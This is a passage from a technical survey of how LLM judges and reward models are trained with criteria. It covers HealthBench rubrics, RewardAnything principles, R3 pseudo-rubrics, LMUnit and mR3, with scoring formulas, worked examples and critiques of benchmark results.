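$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ compares the judge's reasons, in the order listed, with a set of human reasons for the same pair. Each time one of the judge's reasons matches a human one, the formula calculates the share of the judge's reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons.

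Suppose the human gave two reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match the human's. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the rationale reward is (1 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.83. If the second and third match instead, the reward falls to (0.5 + 0.67)/2, or 0.58, because an irrelevant reason came first. A judge with no matching reasons gets 0 even when its verdict is right.

With this reward, training no longer reinforces lucky guesses backed by poor reasons. But the reward applies to the reasons in a judgement, so it could still miss a rubric that the judge writes and then ignores. The method also requires human reasons for every training pair, which brings back some of the labour that self-generated criteria were meant to save.

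## How do people write criteria, and how is a model trained to follow them?

People write criteria for a judge as general principles or as expert rubrics for a single prompt. For a question about why ice floats, an expert rubric might give points for mentioning density and explaining the open lattice. Those criteria wouldn't help a judge grade a response to a different prompt, such as a request for a condolence letter.

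Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, but each item is narrow enough for an ordinary language model to check. A principle takes one sentence to write, but the judge model has to interpret it for each prompt and may need training to do that reliably.

### HealthBench: a rubric for every conversation

HealthBench is a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion targets one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the user to a doctor when necessary. It is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero, and negative points mark a fault in the answer.

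A language model reads the answer with one criterion at a time and decides whether the criterion applies. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring, which has two stages. Write $w_{ij}$ for the points of criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 if it does not. The score for one conversation is

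$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},0)}$$

so an answer that earns every positive point and commits no fault scores 1. The overall score is the mean of $s_i$ over all conversations, with a negative mean raised to 0.

Suppose a parent asks how much honey to give a nine-month-old baby with a cough. An invented rubric and three possible answers might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
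| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that honey can cause botulism in babies under one | +10 | yes | yes | no |
| Lists signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +7 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests safe relief, such as fluids | +3 | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends a cough medicine that is unsafe at this age | −8 | no | yes | yes |
| Score | | 13/20 = 0.65 | 12/20 = 0.60 | −8/20 = −0.40 |

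Answer 3's score of −0.40 offsets marks the model received in other conversations. If another conversation scored 0.65, the mean of the two would be 0.125. Raising the −0.40 to zero before averaging would give a mean of 0.325 and hide part of the harm.

Answer 2 recommends an unsafe medicine but scores almost as high as Answer 1, which only leaves out the warning signs. Any weighted sum has this problem, because points from other criteria can offset a failure that should veto the answer. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" and uses thresholds for its own cases instead.

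### Do specific rubrics judge better?

In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria ($G$) and a language model grades answers against them ($J$). *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested how much the detail of these human criteria matters by asking several Qwen models to tell good answers to HealthBench conversations from bad ones. The models judged with no criteria, with five general ones (accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following), with 37 criteria that many conversations share, and with the full rubric for each conversation.

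The models picked the good answer most often when they had the full rubric. With coarser criteria they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties.

The choice of bad answers probably exaggerates the difference. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, Dhole gave a language model the real question and rubrics for unrelated questions, and told it to follow those rubrics. Such an answer can be clear and well organised but miss what the user needed, and grading it on a criterion like "communication quality" won't reveal that. Two serious attempts at the same question would be a harder test for the specific rubric.

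### HealthBench in 2026

Models have improved quickly on HealthBench. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scores 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 with thinking 67.2%. By November 2026, strong models were becoming hard to tell apart on the test. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI, tested eight models on HealthBench and left it out of the index because their scores barely differed.

HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 cases in which clinicians put professional questions to a model. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of these cases too. The score includes a correction for answer length, which is sensible with any checklist because a longer answer has more chances to mention something that earns points. OpenAI still uses both this test and the original HealthBench, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

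Rubrics for fixed prompts can become less useful over time, because a criterion no longer distinguishes between models once all their answers meet it. In training, a criterion that all of a policy's sampled answers meet adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean from each reward.

### Expert time

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest figures on the work of writing criteria. It is a test for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with ±4 and ±5 reserved for mandatory requirements. No language model drafted any criteria, because Sharma and colleagues worried that people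 who only review a model's draft will anchor on it.

The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt, including the work on the prompt itself. At that rate, rubrics for the 237,000 items in DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning would take 6.6 million hours, a year's full-time work for about 3,300 people. Sharma and colleagues recruited experts with a strong background in science or engineering and let them choose domains they knew, but these experts weren't specialists in each subject, and their time costs less than physicians' time.

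A simpler procedure for writing rubrics by hand would take less work, but probably still too much for use at training scale. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) calls hand-writing rubrics at that scale "fundamentally impractical" and instead uses people's choices between reports to train a model that writes the rubrics.

### Disagreement among experts

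Experts can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians judged answers against 34 criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each answer on a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

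The physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Even with a shared written criterion, the physicians disagreed only about a third less often than that.

Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that a few unusually strict doctors or badly worded criteria caused the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. When they removed the votes of the seven most atypical physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that call for a value judgement drew somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

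The conversation itself mattered more. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that fuller prompts would help more than better rubrics. However, even missing context explains only about 3% of the variation.

The disagreement also limits how well a judge can be evaluated. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, with both rates between 55% and 75%, so a better judge would be hard to identify from these labels.

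These numbers concern physicians who apply the same criterion. They don't measure how differently two physicians would write a rubric for the same conversation, and those differences could be larger. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no rationale for the choice and weight of each item, so different items may follow different personal standards. GAPS is a rival benchmark that generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, so its developers have an interest in making this criticism, but the weights do affect scores. In the honey example, changing the −8 to −10 lowers Answer 2's score from 0.60 to 0.50, and the rubric gives no reason to prefer either value.

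Expert rubrics are also limited by the setting the experts work in. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench does not cover China's clinical guidelines, so a hospital there would need rubrics written by other physicians.

### RewardAnything: 200 principles for any prompt

General principles spread the cost of writing over many prompts. Yu and colleagues, from Peking University, the Chinese technology company Tencent and two other universities, published RewardAnything in June 2025. They curated 200 principles by hand in five categories:

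| Category | Example, in paraphrase |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Give detail, with relevant examples |
| Structure | Organise the information clearly |
| Tone | Be encouraging and helpful |
| Logic | Show coherent thinking |
| Style | Use clear, concise language without jargon |

The researchers trained the model on 150 of the principles and kept 50 for their own benchmark, RABench. On the ice question, the example principle about content favours the long answer and the one about style favours the short one, which is the kind of conflict a principle-following judge has to handle. But almost everyone wants coherent thinking, so a judge given that principle could ignore it, rank the answers by general quality and still get most of the ranking right.

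### People wrote the principles, models wrote the labels

Yu and colleagues had language models produce examples of correct judgements, because a principle does not come with any. Each training example starts with a principle and a prompt from an existing preference dataset. Several language models, each instructed to follow the principle, answer the prompt. Four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then score each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the principle and rank the answers.

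A program merges the four judges' rankings. It takes one judge's ranking and searches for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough judges support, for example three out of four. It repeats this for the other judges' rankings and keeps the longest sequence it finds.

The result is less of a consensus than its name suggests. Suppose two of the four judges rank the answers A, B, C, D and the other two rank them A, C, D, B. All four agree on the order A, C, D but disagree about where B belongs. Yu and colleagues' published pseudocode adds B at the end and takes all the scores from one judge, here the first, which rated B second best. The label therefore ranks B last but gives it the second-highest score.

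The procedure produced about 4,000 examples, which Yu and colleagues count as equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. That is about 43 pairs per example, close to the 45 that ten answers would yield. Human annotators checked the rankings in RABench but not these training labels. People therefore contributed the principles, while labels from four commercial and open models determined what each principle meant in practice. One principle includes the phrase "gentle teasing", and if the four models misinterpret it in the same way, RewardAnything learns that error too.

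Even so, these labels remove the incentive that DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 give a judge to disobey its criteria. In RewardAnything, the correct ranking depends on the principle $p$, which comes from the data rather than the judge, so a judge that follows "be concise" and picks the short answer is rewarded.

A judge trained on this data could still learn to recognise a strong model's work and rank it first without attending closely to the principle. SALMON's data reuses the same answers under opposing instructions, but here the answers are new for each combination of prompt and principle, and every model tries to follow the principle it receives. The models range from Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and stronger models usually follow instructions better.

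### A reward that counts the size of a mistake

RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers together, reasons in text, then gives each answer a score and ranks the whole list. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO on twenty sampled judgements per input. Each judgement earns

$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.85\,R_{\text{accuracy}}$$

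The format reward checks that the judgement contains reasoning, is machine-readable, includes both scores and a ranking, and covers the answers, and that the scores and ranking agree.

The accuracy reward compares the judgement with the label in four ways. It penalises pairs in the wrong order, compares the mean and spread of the scores, gives partial credit for scores that are nearly right, and measures how well the two rankings agree, with emphasis on the top places.

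The penalty for wrong pairs depends on how far apart the answers are. Yu and colleagues describe it in words, and one formula that fits the description is

$$P=\frac{\sum_{g_a>g_b}(g_a-g_b)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge ranks } b \text{ above } a]}{\sum_{g_a>g_b}(g_a-g_b)}$$

where $g_a$ is the label's score for answer $a$. In their example, the label gives A 5 points, B 2 and C 1. The gaps are 3 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 1 between B and C, which add up to 8. A judge that swaps A and B loses 3/8, while one that swaps B and C loses only 1/8. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, would treat the two mistakes alike. It counts the pairs in the right order, subtracts those in the wrong order and divides by the total, which gives 1/3 in both cases.

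This suits a judge that will be used to train a policy. The first mistake teaches the policy to prefer a poor answer to an excellent one, whereas the second only mixes up the order of two poor answers. It also works well with labels from language models, which are least reliable when two answers are nearly equal.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Yu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the share of answer pairs in RABench that the judge put in the right order:

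| Version | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| No format reward | 78.5 |
| Reward only for exact matches with the label | 78.2 |
| No written reasoning when judging | 73.9 |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |

Dropping the principles lowered the score by more than 14 points. Of the changes in the table, supervised fine-tuning lowered it the most, leaving the model nine points worse than no training at all. Yu and colleagues think the model memorised its examples instead of learning to apply principles. Another possible cause is that the labels consist of scores and rankings without reasoning, so a model that imitates them may stop reasoning before it judges. Imitation can still help, since DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 both began with fine-tuning on written judgements and gained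 from it.

Training on pairs improved on the untrained model by only two points. A pair shows which answer is better but not by how much, so the accuracy reward loses most of its detail. Lists also require fewer calls, since RewardAnything ranks all the answers in one.

Yu and colleagues got the figure of 73.9 by switching off reasoning in a model that had learned to use it, so the result shows that RewardAnything depends on its reasoning. A model trained without reasoning from the start might do better or worse.

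### Two scores on RM-Bench

On RM-Bench, the test with wrong answers that are longer or better formatted, Yu and colleagues told RewardAnything to put correctness ahead of length and presentation. They report an overall score of 86.4, the highest in their comparison. NVIDIA researchers give 83.1 for the same results. The difference comes from how each team averaged the four domains:

| Domain | Score | Number of samples |
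| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 76.7 | 129 |
| Mathematics | 90.3 | 529 |
| Code | 75.2 | 228 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 441 |

The maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard noticed that 86.4 is not the average of the four domain scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, worked out where it came from. If every sample counts equally, mathematics and safety make up almost three quarters of the total, and they happen to be RewardAnything's best domains:

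$$\frac{76.7\cdot129+90.3\cdot529+75.2\cdot228+90.2\cdot441}{1327}=86.4$$

RM-Bench weights each domain equally, so RewardAnything's overall score is $(76.7+90.3+75.2+90.2)/4=83.1$, and this is the figure to compare with other models. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 that specialises in long reasoning scores 83.9, so the correction moves it ahead of RewardAnything, which is a quarter of its size. On the hard part of the benchmark, the correction lowers RewardAnything's score from 84.4 to 81.5, still well above this RM-R1's 76.7. The result is therefore still evidence that an explicit principle can counteract a bias towards long answers.

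Wang and colleagues also found a strong position bias. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything chose correctly 77.1% of the time when the right answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 62.6% of the pairs. Its training reward has no term for giving the same verdict when the answers are swapped.

### How to word a principle

Yu and colleagues tested different wordings of principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a short correct answer is compared with a detailed wrong one. One set of principles varied the priority of length and correctness. RewardAnything scored 82.5 when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6 when length could only break ties. It scored markedly lower when length and correctness were equally important.

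Another set of principles varied in clarity. The vaguest was to prefer good responses. The second was to prefer accurate and detailed responses. The third added rules that correctness comes first, then detail, then formatting, and that a short correct answer always beats a detailed wrong one. The third worked best. The second did worse than the vaguest, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the model having to resolve the conflict between accuracy and detail itself.

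The lower score for "accurate and detailed" may be partly due to the judge following that principle literally, since the wrong answer in these pairs is the detailed one. The best-scoring principle describes the test's own answer key almost exactly. The experiment shows that RewardAnything can use a ranking of priorities when given one, but it doesn't establish that longer or more structured principles are better for every purpose.

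For someone who wants full explanations of why ice floats, "correctness comes first; between two correct answers, prefer the one that explains more" is a safer wording than "be correct and thorough". Yu and colleagues leave open how much small changes in phrasing affect the verdict, and whether someone could word a principle to manipulate the judge.

### How much can 200 principles cover?

A single team chose all 200 principles. The five categories all describe qualities of a text, and none is dedicated to safety or professional rules. Each of the 150 training principles yielded about 27 examples, far more than a rubric for one prompt can, but the principles reflect that team's idea of what users might ask for.

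Wang and colleagues criticise this approach as narrow and contrast it with their own set of 1,414 distinct principles, which they extracted from human annotators' comments. That count somewhat overstates the variety of the set, since more than half of the principles are a single word, such as "clarity", and many of the others are close variants. A hand-written principle can set out an order of priorities that one word cannot express. One advantage of the annotators' comments is that they came from more than 7,000 people who were describing real answers.

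## How are pseudo-rubrics made from annotation datasets?

RewardAnything's developers began with principles and then had to produce labels, but other researchers began with labels from public datasets. These datasets hold millions of judgements of model answers, many of them scores for a named quality such as helpfulness or coherence. The datasets often don't define the scores, so a reader can't tell what separates a 3 from a 4.

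A *pseudo-rubric* is a definition of an annotation score that a language model writes after the score has been given. The score serves as the answer key for training a judge. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) built the main family of judges that use such rubrics. The name comes from Wang and colleagues, who call R3's criteria "pseudorubrics".

### From a bare score to a training record

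Suppose a dataset contains the question of why ice floats, the answer "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands when it freezes", and the label "helpfulness: 4 out of 5". Under R3's procedure, a model first reads the task ("rate how helpful the answer is"), the question, and a few sample rubrics for unrelated tasks. It doesn't see the answer or the label. It might write this:

| Score | Description |
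| --- | --- |
| 1 | Does not address why ice floats, or is entirely wrong |
| 2 | Mentions something relevant but gives a wrong reason |
| 3 | Says that ice is less dense than water, without explaining why |
| 4 | Also says that water expands on freezing, but not what causes this |
| 5 | Explains density, expansion and the open lattice of molecules |

A second model, which also isn't given the label, grades the answer by this rubric. It gives a 4 because the answer mentions expansion but not the lattice. This matches the label, so the developers keep the example. The finished record has an input (the task, question, answer and rubric) and a target (the reasoning, a short explanation and the score of 4). The judge learns to produce the target from the input.

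### From 4 million examples to 4,000

R3 came out in May 2025, with a revision in 2026. Its developers prepared the training data in six steps:

1. They collected more than 4 million examples from 45 public sources, covering chat, mathematics, code and classification. They converted these to three formats: pointwise scores from 1 to 5, pairwise choices, and true-or-false verdicts on a single answer (binary).
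2. They selected 20,000 varied examples, with a quota for each source.
3. They gave every example a rubric.
4. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged each example by its rubric and wrote out its reasoning. About a fifth of these reasoning traces were repetitive or too long, and GPT-4.1 mini shortened the longest.
5. They removed every example on which DeepSeek-R1's verdict differed from the label, which left 13,772.
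6. Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged the remaining examples five times each without reasoning. The developers removed those it got right every time, which left 3,949.

Writing reasoning traces for 4 million examples would have cost too much, so the choice of the 20,000 mattered. A program grouped similar examples into clusters and took the quarter of its selection that lay closest to each cluster's centre. It then added examples one at a time, each time picking the one with the highest value of

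$$0.5\,\mathrm{sim}(x,c)\;-\;0.5\max_{x'\in R}\mathrm{sim}(x,x')$$

where $c$ is the cluster's centre, $R$ is the set of examples chosen so far, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity in meaning. The first term favours typical examples and the second penalises near-duplicates.

DeepSeek-R1 was not given the known answer as a hint, so it could not reach its verdicts by justifying that answer. Some of the training judgements for DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 came from models that were given this hint.

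R3 learns by supervised fine-tuning, imitating the traces and verdicts. Anugraha and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the 14,000 examples, which raised the RM-Bench score from 83.5 to 83.8 but lowered the RewardBench score from 90.2 to 89.7. It took about 112 GPU hours instead of 8.

### Most of R3's rubrics contain no criteria

The five-level rubric in the ice example represents a minority of R3's data. The source of the rubric depends on the format:

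| Format | Share of the 20,000 | Source of the rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | 67.5% | A template in three phrasings |
| Pointwise | 27.5% | The original dataset, or GPT-4.1 mini if it had none |
| Binary | 5.0% | A template in three phrasings |

One pairwise template reads "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2", followed by the same sentence with the numbers swapped. A binary template defines "true" as an answer that correctly corresponds to the input. Varying the phrasing keeps the model from memorising one sentence, but none of the pairwise versions gives a reason to prefer an answer, so any criterion in these examples has to come from the task description. In one printed pair, the description includes an instruction for the judge to evaluate factual accuracy.

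Some pointwise examples already had full rubrics. The Feedback Collection, the training data for Prometheus, makes up 13% of R3's 20,000 examples. One of its items includes an answer that gives the number of primes between 1 and 100 as 30, when there are 25. Under the original rubric, a score of 1 is only for conclusions that are entirely false, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer a 1. Excluding the Feedback Collection, at most about 15% of R3's examples can have a five-level rubric that a model wrote to fit an existing score.

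Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test item requires R3 to generalise to a new rubric or prompt, because the rubrics are specific to each instance. FeedbackBench, the Feedback Collection's test set, does contain new rubrics. But RM-Bench and RewardBench consist of pairs, for which R3 uses a template rubric, so only their prompts and answers are new.

### R3's results

The largest R3 judges have 14 billion parameters. The best of them used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The first five columns of scores come from RM-Bench:

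| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Mean | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 76.4 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| R3, 14,000 examples | 73.4 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 89.6 |
| R3, 4,000 examples, LoRA | 74.6 | 93.9 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 91.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B reasoning version | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

R3 matches a judge more than twice its size, with far less training data. It beats its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which scores 78.8 on RM-Bench. Removing 10,000 easy examples did not hurt its performance.

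However, all of the improvement on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. In safety and chat, where criteria should matter most, the 14-billion-parameter judges did slightly worse than the untrained model. But R3's smaller versions improved in all four domains, and the LoRA version's score on RewardBench's Chat Hard items rose from 78.5 to 85.1.

FeedbackBench is a better test of grading by a rubric because each item has its own rubric. The judge's agreement with the reference scores (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.67 for the untrained model to 0.72 for R3. Prometheus reached 0.79, but it was trained specifically on this kind of data.

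Training made the judges worse at matching one set of human labels, which marked whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 72.5% to 65.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 70.2% to 68.5% for the largest.

### Training without rubrics

Anugraha and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-14B, LoRA and the 14,000 examples. They converted BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, to true-or-false items.

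| Version | RM-Bench | RewardBench | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full R3 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| No short explanation | 83.1 | 90.2 | 91.7 |
| Random sampling | 77.0 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| No rubrics | 76.3 | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| No reasoning traces | 71.2 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.5 | 88.7 | 91.8 |

Without rubrics, the RM-Bench score falls by 7.2 points and the BBH score by 6.8. The last row makes it doubtful that these drops measure the value of good criteria. Compared with the untrained model, training without rubrics lowered the RM-Bench score by 5.2 points, while the full method raised it by only 2.

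The content of the rubrics can't explain much of this loss. RM-Bench contains pairs and BBH contains true-or-false items, and for both formats the missing rubric was a template. A judge can't learn to find a bug in a program from a sentence stating that one response is preferred. The template may help by fixing the format of the task and the meaning of each verdict. The model may also be sensitive to its training set, since random sampling reduced the RM-Bench score almost as much, and training on half the examples reduced it to 75.6.

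Removing the reasoning traces hurt performance the most, leaving the model ten points below its untrained score on RM-Bench. This supports the suspicion that RewardAnything's fine-tuning failed because its labels contained no reasoning.

### LMUnit: old scores, written rubrics and synthetic tests

In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) combined existing labels with criteria from other sources. They call each criterion a "unit test", after the small automatic checks programmers run on code. A unit test for an answer about medical records might be "Does the response explain how shared technical standards help hospitals exchange data?" The judge scores an answer on one test at a time.

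LMUnit's training data included 50,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset, with ratings for five qualities. Another 10,000 examples, with detailed rubrics, came from the Prometheus data. Language models generated the remaining 24,000 or so, about half of them with specific criteria. According to Wang and colleagues, LMUnit also uses ten coarse rubrics that its developers wrote by hand.

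For the synthetic data, a model wrote unit tests for a prompt and then answers that met each test to different degrees. Because these criteria were written before the answers and scores, the scores had no earlier, unrecorded reasons behind them. HelpSteer2's advantage is that it rates each answer separately on five qualities. An answer can be high on verbosity and low on correctness, so a judge can't predict both ratings if it ignores the criterion.

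LMUnit reads its score from the probabilities it assigns to the whole numbers from 0 to 6:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{k=0}^{6}k\,\Pr(s=k)$$

If the model gives a 4 a probability of 70% and a 5 a probability of 30%, the score is 4.3. Two answers that would both get a whole-number score of 4 can therefore still be ranked.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested several mixtures of rating data on a 70-billion-parameter model. FLASK and BiGGen-Bench measure how well a judge's scores for specific qualities correlate with reference scores. The correlations here are multiplied by 100.

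| Training data | FLASK | BiGGen-Bench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.0 | 42.3 | 91.3 |
| + Prometheus | 64.9 | 59.3 | 91.4 |
| + synthetic examples with rubrics | 71.6 | 67.9 | 91.7 |

The examples with rubrics greatly improved grading by specific criteria but made almost no difference on RewardBench. Training on the five broad qualities in HelpSteer2 was enough for the judge to pick the better of two answers, but not to apply detailed criteria. This is another reason not to evaluate R3's rubrics by its RewardBench score.

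Written reasoning raised R3's scores but lowered LMUnit's. When LMUnit wrote a rationale before its score, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 70.0, and extra training on good and bad rationales recovered only 1.1 points. The base models may account for the difference, since R3 started from Qwen3-14B, which was already a reasoning model, while LMUnit started from Llama 3.1, which is not.

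### mR3: the dataset's own criteria, in 72 languages

R3's English training data limits it. The best R3 judge scored slightly lower than Qwen3-14B without R3 training on three benchmarks that test other languages. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 72 languages with 100,000 examples from six sources.

They also improved the rubrics. For pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the rubric has seven levels, from "Response 1 is far superior" to the reverse. It puts helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, following the dataset's own criteria for choosing a response. For safety data, the rubric uses the dataset's definition of unsafe content. These rubrics are much closer to what the annotators had in mind than R3's templates are.

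GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the reasoning. It judged each example three times: with an English rubric and English reasoning, with a translated rubric and English reasoning, and with both rubric and reasoning in the example's language. The developers kept an example only if all three verdicts matched the label, then removed those that a smaller model always got right. From the remaining 441,000 or so, they selected a final 100,000, favouring harder examples.

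| Judge | m-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| R3, 14B | 88.1 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| mR3, 14B | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |

The gains are small, between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more, for instance 3.1 points on m-RewardBench. English rubrics with English reasoning still worked best overall, though reasoning in the user's language improved the most with training. The figure of 72 languages also overstates how broad the data is. Eight widely used languages supply 61% of the examples, while 22 others have only 34 examples in total.

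### The label came before the rubric

A model wrote the pseudo-rubric after the original annotators had labeled the data, so they never saw it. (Some weren't people, since GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's scores.) Each label reflects the standard its annotator actually used, but the training record presents it as the correct result under the pseudo-rubric.

The labeller who gave the ice answer a 4 may have wanted an everyday example, such as an ice cube in a glass. Under the rubric, the answer loses that point because it doesn't mention the lattice. The record is still usable, because 4 is the right score under the rubric. But suppose another labeller likes short answers and gives "Ice is less dense than liquid water" a 5, when the rubric score is 3. Training a judge on that record would teach it to disregard its rubric.

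A study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggests how far private standards can differ. Fifteen experienced annotators compared answers to 20 queries. Those who chose the answer they preferred agreed barely more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Another group first checked each answer against four to eight unit tests written for the query, and their kappa was 0.52. With a general quality specification, agreement fell between these two levels.

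The study is small, and the unit tests narrowed the comparison to accuracy and support from source documents, so some of the added agreement comes from answering a simpler question. Datasets with careful annotation guidelines should also have agreement above 0.04. But when annotators choose freely, a rubric written afterwards has no single standard to recover. "Helpfulness" is especially broad. Wang and colleagues, who extract principles from annotators' comments, left it out of their data because it expresses an overall judgement of quality.

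### What R3's filter can and cannot repair

R3's filter removes an example when DeepSeek-R1, applying the rubric, disagrees with the old label. This removes many examples whose labels don't fit the rubric. Suppose the label is correct under the rubric in 60% of examples, and DeepSeek-R1 reaches the correct score in 80% of those. Then 48% of all examples pass with a correct label. In the other 40%, DeepSeek-R1 matches the label only by making a mistake. If that happens one time in ten, another 4% pass with an incorrect label. The share of correct labels therefore rises from 60% to 48/52, or about 92%.

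That calculation assumes that DeepSeek-R1 and the annotators make errors independently. If both favor long answers more than the rubric allows, DeepSeek-R1 might match half of the unsound labels. Then 20% of all examples pass with an unsound label, and only 48/68, or 71%, of the passing examples have sound ones. Agreement between two judges with the same bias is weak evidence that either followed the rubric.

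The filter also changes what the data is about. These approximate figures follow from the rounded shares that Anugraha and colleagues report for each source:

| Source | Before the filter | After the filter | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics pairs (Math-Step-DPO) | 3,000 | 2,890 | 96% |
| Code pairs (AceCodePair) | 3,000 | 2,750 | 92% |
| Feedback Collection | 2,600 | 1,240 | 48% |
| UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 830 | 41% |

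Nearly all the mathematics and code examples remained, while more than half of the examples from the two sources of graded answers were removed. Chance explains part of the difference, because a guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Pseudo-rubrics don't explain all of the loss, because the Feedback Collection had its rubrics from the start and lost almost as much as UltraFeedback. Only about a quarter of the pointwise examples with a label of 3 remained. After the removal of easy examples, mathematics and code pairs made up 47% of the data, up from 30%.

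The filter discards examples where DeepSeek-R1's judgement differs from the label, without finding out why. The rubric or the label may be wrong, or DeepSeek-R1 may have made a mistake. The labeller who gave the one-line answer a 5 had a legitimate preference, but this kind of filter removes it. The remaining data over-represents labellers who judge helpfulness much as the model does. Rewriting the rubric to fit the label might have saved the example, but R3's procedure doesn't include that step.

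Bad reasoning can also pass if the verdict matches the label. In one printed training record, DeepSeek-R1 compares two answers about the actor Raphael Sbarge for factual accuracy. It rightly rejects the answer that gives Sbarge the lead in the film *Blade*, but then claims to have looked this up and found him in the smaller part of Dr Curtis Webb, whom Tim Guinee played. It also accepts the other answer's statement that Sbarge played Pinocchio in the series *Once Upon a Time*, though he played Jiminy Cricket. The verdict was still correct, so R3 was trained on this trace. Such errors may be rare, since five of R3's developers gave a sample of traces an average of 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness.

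Filtering also can't add opposing labels for the same answers, which SALMON's data had. Each old label reflects only one standard, and if the rubric describes quality in general, a judge can often get the right score without reading the rubric.

A direct test of pseudo-rubrics would be to have the original annotators use them to rescore a sample, but neither R3's nor mR3's human checks included this. R3's raters looked at reasoning traces. For mR3, 20 native speakers of 12 languages gave the rubrics 2.93 out of 3 for how well they fit the task and 2.72 for how easy they were to score with, though a rubric can do well on both and still conflict with the labels.

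## Can criteria be recovered from people's comments and choices?

A written comment records the reasons an annotator thought to mention. For example, someone comparing two answers about why ice floats might write that the long one gives the cause and the short one leaves it out. A preference pair without a comment shows only which answer was preferred, so a model has to infer the reasons by comparing the two texts.

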